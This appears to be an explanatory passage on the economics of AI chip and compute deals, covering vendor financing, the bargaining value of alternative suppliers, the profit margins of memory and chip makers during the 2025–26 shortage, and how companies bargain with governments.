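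In the first deal, half of what Anthropic promised to spend could come back to it as investment. Anthropic gets cash before its customers have paid for the computing. Microsoft secures a large customer and sells it Nvidia's chips. Microsoft and Nvidia both receive shares in a fast-growing company, but they also take on more risk. If Anthropic's revenue collapsed, Microsoft would lose both a customer and the value of its investment.

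AMD's deal is more unusual because the supplier pays the buyer with its own shares. OpenAI receives them in stages as it deploys chips and as AMD's share price rises, and the last stage requires a price of $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. AMD offered so much because it had a small share of the market, and an order from OpenAI would show other buyers that its chips could replace Nvidia's.

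A second supplier can save a developer money even if the developer never buys from it. Suppose some computing capacity is worth $100 to a developer and costs a supplier $40 to provide. If neither has an alternative, they split the $60 gain equally and the price is $70. Now suppose the developer could instead gain $30 by using a rival's chips, after paying for them and for rewriting its software. That $30 is its outside option, so only the other $30 is left to split. The developer ends up with $45 and the price falls to $55. SemiAnalysis estimated in late 2025 that OpenAI had cut the cost of its Nvidia chips by about 30% in roughly this way, before using any of Google's TPUs.

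An alternative supplier strengthens a buyer's bargaining position only if the buyer can actually switch, which takes engineering work. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that customers adapt their data, security processes and staff skills to one provider and then find it expensive to leave. Anthropic has kept its choices open by running its models on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic signed expanded deals with Google and Amazon in April 2026 and added the cloud company CoreWeave, while Amazon aimed to bring a gigawatt of Trainium online for Anthropic within the year.

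OpenAI has ordered chips of its own design in partnership with the American company Broadcom. Custom chips help a developer bargain with Nvidia, but not with TSMC or the memory makers.

The xAI deal illustrates how much a buyer may pay when spare capacity runs out. If Anthropic paid the full $15 billion for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, compared with the $2 DeepSeek assumed when it estimated V3's cost. The true figure is lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. Anthropic could afford one because its annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. xAI's owners seem to have thought it could earn more by renting those chips to a stronger competitor than by using them for its own models.

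### Who gained from the shortage

Profit margins show which companies had the most power over prices when memory and chips became scarce. The margins in the table come from the companies' own accounts. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of making the product, and operating margin also subtracts research and administration.

| Company | Measure | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
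|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | Gross margin | 38% | 56% |
| SK hynix | Operating margin | 41% | 58% |
| TSMC | Gross margin | 59% | 62% |
| Nvidia | Gross margin | 73% | 75% |

The memory makers gained most. SK hynix's operating margin reached about 72% in the first quarter of 2026. This fits the earlier point that three suppliers with no spare capacity can charge almost as much as a single supplier could. It also reflects the memory industry's cycle of gluts and shortages, so these margins may not last once new factories open.

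Nvidia had high margins before the shortage and kept them. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, and higher memory prices add $6 to the cost. Nvidia could keep its $75 profit by charging $106, but it would have to charge $124 to keep its 75% margin. Its margin did not fall, which suggests that it raised prices by more than the extra cost, though long-term memory contracts and a shift to more profitable products could also have protected its margin. TSMC's margin rose only a little, although it is harder to replace than any memory maker. It may be keeping prices moderate to discourage customers from financing a rival, or to avoid provoking the US government.

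Companies that already owned chips also gained from the 30% rise in GPU rental prices. The leading developers paid the higher prices but could pass on some of the cost. Anthropic's compute bill reportedly rose from $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. The second-quarter bill was about half its revenue at May's rate. Smaller developers with slower-growing sales had to compete for the same chips. Makers of phones and computers had to pay more for the memory that AI did not use.

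### When a company can bargain with a state

A company can play governments against each other when several want what it offers and it needs only one of them. Nvidia did this in Washington by warning that Huawei would take the Chinese market, and it won licences. But each shipment to China needed the consent of both Washington and Beijing, so Nvidia had to give Washington a share of its sales and still could not get Beijing to accept most of the chips. A company choosing where to put a data centre is in a much better position, because it needs only one willing host.

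Governments can more easily forbid a sale or stop using a product than force a company to provide something it has refused. Washington could stop a sale of H20 chips overnight, and the Pentagon could remove Claude without Anthropic's help. Compelling a company to supply a product is especially hard when its engineers must keep updating that product. The Defense Production Act might give the government that power over an AI developer, but no court has yet ruled on such a use. A developer's protection also depends on the government having other suppliers. If one company's model were far better than any other, the Pentagon would have a stronger reason to compel the company to cooperate and would be less able to do without it.

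When a state and a company need each other over many years, they tend to exchange things in stages, each holding something back in case the other stops cooperating. The Gulf deals, TSMC's American factories and ASML's dealings with the Dutch government all work this way. These arrangements are slow and leave a lot of room for disputes, but they have moved more chips and money than the ultimatums have.
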